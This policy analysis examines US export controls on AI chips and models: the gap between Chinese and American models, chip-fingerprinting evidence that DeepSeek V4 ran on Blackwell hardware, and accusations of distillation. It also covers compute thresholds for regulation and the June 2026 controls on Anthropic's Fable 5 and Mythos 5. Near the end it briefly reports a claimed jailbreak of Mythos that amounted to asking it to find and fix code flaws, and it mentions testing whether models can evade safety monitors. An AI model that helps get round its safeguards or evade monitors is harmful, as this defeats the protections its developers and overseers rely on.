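The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. It put the model about eight months behind, compared with only about two months on the tests DeepSeek had reported. The choice of tests explains the difference. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 against 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so the unpublished one is the better guide. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department,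 which runs the export controls, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results.

Other measurements make the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. That is a difference in scores, and gaining a few points can still take months.

In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two American models (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Some analysts thought it could cut the gap to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Four days later, K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American study of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models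 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In December its successor, K3.1 Pro, still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*).

So Chinese developers were still behind in late 2026, though the gap varies greatly by task. It is unclear whether the controls kept them behind, because Epoch's series starts after the first controls, leaving no earlier period for comparison, and American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

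The lag is more useful for testing a prediction. In January 2025 Amodei expected the difference in chip stocks to "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres, and Ball thought the gap between the two countries' best models could widen again. By April 2026 the lag was eight months by CAISI's estimate, almost the same as Epoch's earlier average. Tighter controls had not produced a visibly larger lag in two and a half years. The delay Heim and Huang describe could still explain this if Chinese companies had spent those years using up old chips, but DeepSeek had found new ones.

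### The chips behind DeepSeek's later models

A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Training alters the numbers but leaves traces of the pattern in the finished weights. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, Will DePue used those traces to identify which chips had generated the numbers. He found that DeepSeek's V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, while both versions of V4 matched Blackwell, the next generation. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires an American licence, and nobody has reported one.

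The matches are very strong. DePue expected the best accidental match among some 6 trillion combinations to be about 8 standard deviations above the noise. The best matches for the six Blackwell models, which include Kimi K3, were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It directly identifies only the chip that produced the starting numbers, and DePue infers that the same kind of chip was used for training.

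DeepSeek apparently used some of the best chips available for V4, so the model is much better evidence that the controls leak than that China can do without advanced chips. DePue estimates that V4 Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. That is well within the limit Amodei had suggested when he argued that smugglers might hide tens of thousands of chips but not millions, yet it was enough to keep DeepSeek only about eight months behind.

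DePue's evidence doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek could have used smuggled chips or rented time on chips in another country. The controls covered shipments but largely didn't cover renting, a gap that Villasenor and the Foundation for American Innovation had pointed out in January 2025. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the US government moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences.

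The two routes can also overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese firms and is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China itself. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Tang. If the suspicion is correct, better enforcement could have kept those chips out of China. But enforcement could not have stopped Chinese companies from lawfully renting chips abroad, because the rule itself failed to prohibit it.

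DeepSeek wants to stop depending on Nvidia. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on them.

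In June a Huawei-led team used 1,000 of the company's chips for the later stages of training a DeepSeek model, the Shenzhen government told reporters (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The long first stage is harder and may take ten thousand chips, which must exchange data quickly and recover when some of them fail. An investor analysis, Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026), expects no clear result before 2027. If V5 succeeds, Villasenor's forecast that China will have both efficient methods and its own chips will look much stronger. But DeepSeek's use of Blackwell chips for V4 suggests that Chinese chips were not yet a good enough replacement.

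### Distillation

Chinese companies can also benefit from American computing power without having the chips, by training their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through middlemen who hid where the requests came from. They called distillation the core of these companies' development, and said the $5.6 million figure for V3 was misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained this way.

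The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models for V3 and R1 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. Both came out after that period and after DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original models, which caused the shock, but most of the models on the list are not.

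When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They were willing to act against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design were just as important.

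Reuters also found that even a small amount of copying can be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and produced 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. A developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. The researchers warned that a developer who relied too much on copying would be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

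If the American official is right, the second premise of the sceptical argument no longer holds, because DeepSeek's success depended on a great deal of computing power that American companies had paid for. But this would also show a weakness in the chip controls. They restrict shipments of hardware, so they can't stop a Chinese company from buying answers from American models, and those answers improve with every advance that American developers make with their extra chips.

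## Can a compute threshold show which AI models need export controls?

Chip controls restrict the hardware that companies use to make models. The diffusion rule of January 2025 also restricted some finished models, based on how many arithmetic operations their training had taken. A threshold like this can help a government decide which models to examine. But it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous, because some developers can train much more capable models than others with the same number of operations. DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best American models with about a thirtieth of the training operations at which the rule began to apply.

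### What the rule controlled

The rule covered a model's weights, which are easy to carry. V3's 671 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up about 671 gigabytes and fit on one hard drive.

Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the controlled category as closed-weight models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) required a licence to send such weights to any country. It would normally refuse one unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of the eighteen close allies. Companies from those countries could move weights abroad without a licence, except to China or other countries under an arms embargo, but only into data centres that met strict security rules. For example, the server area could have no windows, the weights had to sit on dedicated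 storage devices, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that open-weight models were exempt. Licensing the export of a file that anyone can download would achieve little, but the exemption oddly let a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil publish them for everyone, including the Chinese army, without one. V3 and R1 would have been exempt however much computing power DeepSeek had used.

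BIS also tied the threshold to the progress of open models. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it exceeded the original threshold.

This exemption compares models by training operations rather than ability, so efficient open models make it useless. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If R1 was the best open model, the exemption applied only to closed models trained with fewer operations than that, which the rule did not cover anyway. Read literally, the rule would have required a licence for a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if it was worse than R1.

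### Mittelsteadt's objections

That wasteful model illustrates Mittelsteadt's point to Reason that "a lot of training" does not by itself make AI "intelligent or risky". He was objecting that a compute threshold catches harmless models. DeepSeek's models suggest that it also misses capable ones, but he did not make that argument in his quoted remarks.

He also objected to the cost. In his Cato Institute statement on the rule's reported withdrawal, he wrote that many people had overlooked the controls on models because the rule was mainly about chips. He thought the licences and the "heavy data center security costs" could hold back American AI companies abroad.

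The government never enforced the rule, so companies never had to bear these costs. In his short statement, Mittelsteadt doesn't discuss the benefits the security would have brought. An American company loses control of its product if its weights are stolen, so it has its own reasons to pay for some of the same protection.

### How much computing power did V3 take?

Developers don't need to count every operation in a training run. They can estimate the total C from the number of active parameters N and the number of tokens D:

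C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from how training works. To predict a token, the model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. For V3:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The threshold was about 30 times higher. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones and the later training stages, which added less than 5 per cent to V3's chip-hours. Neither omission comes close to accounting for the difference. Even if V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold.

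V3's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each H800 averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. At that speed, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 81 million chip-hours and cost about $160 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. That would take four and a half years on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, or 34 days for a company with 100,000 H800s.

Reason also paraphrased Mittelsteadt as saying that every model at the time was below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about a third of the threshold amount of compute. But Elon Musk's xAI had roughly 100,000 H100 chips when it trained Grok 3, released that February. A few weeks of training on that many chips would have been enough to cross the threshold, so the claim was probably true of most models but may have been false of Grok 3.

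### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as RAND reports, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ in December 2026. A developer could then stay just under the threshold and build a model that would have taken more than 7 × 10²⁶ operations when the rule came out. The models that fall below the threshold would become more capable each year.

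A fixed compute threshold would also catch more models each year, because companies keep buying chips and spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

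So there are good reasons to move the threshold in both directions. A government that wants to supervise only the few most advanced developers should raise it as training runs grow. A government worried about a particular ability, such as helping to design a weapon, should lower it as that ability takes less compute to produce, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

### The case for a threshold

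Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine what precautions it needed. Regulators would update the threshold as the technology changed and combine it with other measures.

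A developer can estimate training compute before buying any computing time, by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. No one can test a model's abilities until it exists, and the results depend on the choice of tests, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. A count of operations is harder to dispute, and a high threshold exempts developers of small models.

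Mittelsteadt's objection is weak against this version, because a developer whose heavily trained model turns out to be harmless has only wasted some time on tests. The objection is much stronger against the diffusion rule, which required a licence as soon as a model crossed the compute threshold. For customers in most of the world, that licence would probably be refused. The rule had no step at which a developer could show that its model was safe to export.

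Dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold are a harder problem for the threshold's defenders, because a first filter is only useful if it flags such models for closer examination.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than the 10²⁶ threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, repeated this the same day, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The operation counts include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

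McCandlish drew the conclusion that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic had been proposing that safety rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ instead. Those would be domestic rules, not export controls, but they face the same difficulty in choosing a number. Epoch AI's estimates, together with the calculation for V3, show what the lower threshold would have caught among some models from 2024 and 2025:

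| Model | Operations | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 update) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated R1 score almost the same on Epoch's capability index, but they fall on opposite sides of the lower threshold. To cover V3, a government would have had to set the threshold at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

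David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks even 10²⁵ operations is too low. In October 2026 he warned that an Anthropic-written bill with that threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he later argued that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that compliance costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge.

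Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that the 10²⁷ figure was far too high for most of its models. Sacks's worry about start-ups is more reasonable. At V3's training speed and GPU rental price, 10²⁵ operations cost about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Limiting the rules to large developers would help, if the law defined "large" by something other than compute.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a different training measure, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use it to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan's figures, as Faisal reports them, show that it can be misleading. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's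 version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

GPT-4.5 had learned to predict text better than o3 but was less capable. This supports Mittelsteadt's general point, although it is evidence about loss rather than compute. Kaplan would rather have laboratories measure a finished model's capabilities, test whether it can evade safety monitors, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research.

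### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had by then tried controlling models without a compute threshold. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei in a letter that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were now under export controls, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The letter followed an outside party's report that it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get round the safeguards its developer had built in. The government was concerned that people could use the models for hacking.

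The order went much further than the diffusion rule. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Under the diffusion rule, BIS had exempted permanent staff of American and allied companies, and it had told approved data centres that they could still let foreign customers use a model over the internet. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by midnight it had shut off both models for everyone. The government had reversed its decision by the start of July.

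Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the episode not to depend on American AI. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai can't have built the model overnight, so the release shows only that it saw a chance to advertise. Still, a foreign business that had lost access without warning would have a good reason to want a model it could run itself.

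A compute threshold might not have spared Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's December statement covered most but not all of its 2026 models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that these two could still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. He reasoned that if Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10²⁶, the roughly threefold improvement in methods he thought had arrived since would mean that, within a year, an equally capable model would need only about 10²⁶, right at the threshold.

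Judging models by what they can do should avoid this problem, but the June order did this poorly. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security reason, and the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The R Street Institute noted that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. If the government had published a capability test in advance and applied it to both companies, the test would have exposed that inconsistency before anyone lost access.
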